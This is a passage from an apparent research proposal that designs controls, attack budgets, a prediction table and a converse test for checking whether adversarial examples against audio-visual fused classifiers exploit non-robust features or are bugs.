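One control replaces each adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same size and keeps the assigned labels. If those labels were chosen at random, the new model should score about 2.9%. If they came from the fixed rule, the model should learn the visible and audible content and mostly predict the class the rule assigns. Any other result would suggest an error in the experiment.

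The fixed rule already guards against robust feature leakage. Researchers could also rebuild the datasets with an adversarially trained source model, as Ilyas and colleagues did for images, but they would first need a robust fused model. Li and colleagues' adversarially trained AudioSet model did only slightly better than their ordinary one when they attacked both inputs.

Kumano and colleagues also tried to prevent leakage by adding the perturbations to random noise instead of photographs. Networks trained on this noise with ℓ2 perturbations recognised 27.9% of real handwritten digits and 30.2% of real clothing pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored only 10.2%. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too different from natural images for the network to generalise. Video is probably closer to CIFAR-10 than to handwritten digits, so failure with this control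 would be only weak evidence against the features account, though success would be good evidence for it.

### Budgets and attack strength

Researchers could set the attack budget for each input by its effect on a model that uses that input alone, for example by choosing the budget that halves the model's accuracy. With Tian and Xu's clean accuracies on Kinetics-Sounds, that would mean reducing the sound-only model from 36% to 18% and the frame-only model from 66% to 33%. This would be fairer than using equal numerical budgets, which would make the comparison between sound and video meaningless. It would also be fairer than removing the same number of percentage points from each model, which would take away a much larger share of the sound-only model's accuracy.

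If halving the sound-only model's accuracy takes a clearly audible change, the attack may be altering robust features, so people should listen to the clips too. The experiment also can't show which input is more fragile, because the budgets are chosen to make the two attacks equally damaging. An attacker who changes both inputs can use both budgets, so higher accuracy from that dataset is not in itself evidence of joint features.

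The attack also has to be strong enough. Ilyas and colleagues used 100 PGD steps, and a test on a fused model should use at least as many, with several random starting points and a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. Researchers should report how often the source model predicts the target class, because a perturbation that fails to produce that prediction may contain little for a new model to learn.

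The test should also use several budgets, because the share of bugs may depend on the budget, as it did for images. Nakkiran's method for making perturbations that do not transfer would be a useful comparison, since new models trained on clips perturbed this way should learn nothing that helps with clean clips.

### New models and other kinds of training

The new models should include one with the source model's architecture, one with different encoders, and one with late fusion. If all of them classify clean clips well, the perturbations contain patterns that several designs can use. If only the model with the source's architecture does, the patterns may be real but usable only by that design.

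Researchers could also train encoders without labels to test whether the features depend on the learning paradigm. A contrastive model would learn to match each perturbed sound with its own video. The researchers would then measure how useful the features are as in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by training a linear classifier on the perturbed clips with their target labels and testing it on clean clips.

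Audio-visual training could be a fairer test than the contrastive training used on images, where learning a faint pattern did little to help the encoder with its training task. When the attack changes both inputs and the targets are random, both perturbations indicate the same target, so learning them helps the model match sounds with videos. Under the fixed rule, learning them helps much less, because the original class already determines the target.

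### Predictions

The results should depend on why attacks on the source model work. The table applies only if the controls above have succeeded. "Inherited features" are fragile patterns in one input. "Additional joint features" means the model uses fragile patterns across both inputs as well as inherited ones.

| Experiment | Inherited features | Additional joint features | Adversarial bugs | Paradigm-specific shortcuts |
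|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input perturbed, the other replaced at random | Above chance | Above chance | Chance | Above chance |
| Both perturbed, fixed rule, original pairs | True class above chance | True class above chance | Mostly the rule's class | True class above chance |
| Re-pairing, compared with the clean control | No extra loss | Extra loss with middle fusion | No useful learning to lose | No extra loss |
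| Late-fusion new model | Learns about as much | Learns less | Learns nothing useful | Learns about as much |
| Contrastive new model | Learns | Learns | Learns nothing useful | Learns little or nothing |
| Ordinary training on a robust paired dataset | More robust | More robust if the dataset also excludes fragile joint features | Little gain | More robust with supervised training only |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same model. For example, if half of the perturbations were bugs and half used inherited features, the new model would probably still score above chance, but lower than if all of the perturbations used features.

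### The converse test

The last row of the table refers to the reverse experiment, in which researchers try to remove non-robust features from the training data. They would rebuild the clips as in the image experiment, using a fused model trained adversarially against attacks on both inputs as the filter. For each clean clip (a, v), they would change the sound and video of a random clip to minimise

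‖ g(a′, v′) − g(a, v) ‖₂

where g is the output of the robust model's second-to-last layer and (a′, v′) is the rebuilt clip. They would then train a new model on the rebuilt clips in the ordinary way and attack it through the sound, the video and both. As on images, a dataset built with an ordinary model as the filter would serve as the control.

With two inputs, different combinations of sound and video can give the same fused output, so the procedure might meet this objective by changing only the sound and leaving the random video as it was. In the illustration where the fused score is 20a + v, raising the audio reading by 0.05 has the same effect as raising the video reading by 1. To prevent this, researchers should match the output of each encoder as well as the fused output, although this may preserve some encoder features that the fused model does not use.

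The starting point matters too. When Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of another photograph, robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 21.85% to 29.40%, and clean accuracy barely changed. But starting from noise took ten times as many steps, and clean accuracy with the control dataset fell from 87.68% to 45.60%. A test on a fused model should therefore use both starting points.

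A clear gain in robustness over the control would support the features account for fused models. The lack of a clear gain would be less informative, because the filter might be too weak, or the rebuilt clips might still contain non-robust features, as robust image datasets seem to.

### Results that would count against the account

The test would refute the claim that a fused model uses useful non-robust features only if the new models failed where the controls showed they could have succeeded. The sound-only and video-only classifiers would have to reproduce the image result, and the attacks on the fused model would have to reach their targets nearly always. The new models, trained with random targets and with the unperturbed input replaced at random, would still have to score within about a percentage point of chance on clean clips. They would also have to fail when trained on the original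 pairs with both inputs perturbed, across several perturbation budgets and architectures. Finally, perturbations added to test clips would have to control the new models' answers, which would show that the models had learned the perturbations but gained nothing useful from them.

That combination of results would suggest adversarial bugs in the fused model, even though models trained on the same sound or video alone use fragile features. The finding would apply only to the dataset and kind of model tested, so researchers should repeat the experiment on a dataset where sound matters more, such as musical performances.

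The claim about joint features could fail separately. If late-fusion models learn as much from the perturbed clips as middle-fusion models do, and re-pairing reduces performance no more than it does with clean clips, there would be no reason to think the attacks use joint features. If supervised models learn something useful but contrastive models don't, the account would apply to supervised fused models but not to fused models in general.

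A high score on clean clips would not show that non-robust features explain most successful attacks, because PGD may add useful features after the label has flipped. To measure how many attacks these features explain, researchers could stop each attack as soon as the label changes and apply the score from *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using four more copies of the fused model. If most of these minimal attacks barely affected the other copies, bugs would explain most of the model's failures, even if the model also relied on non-robust features.
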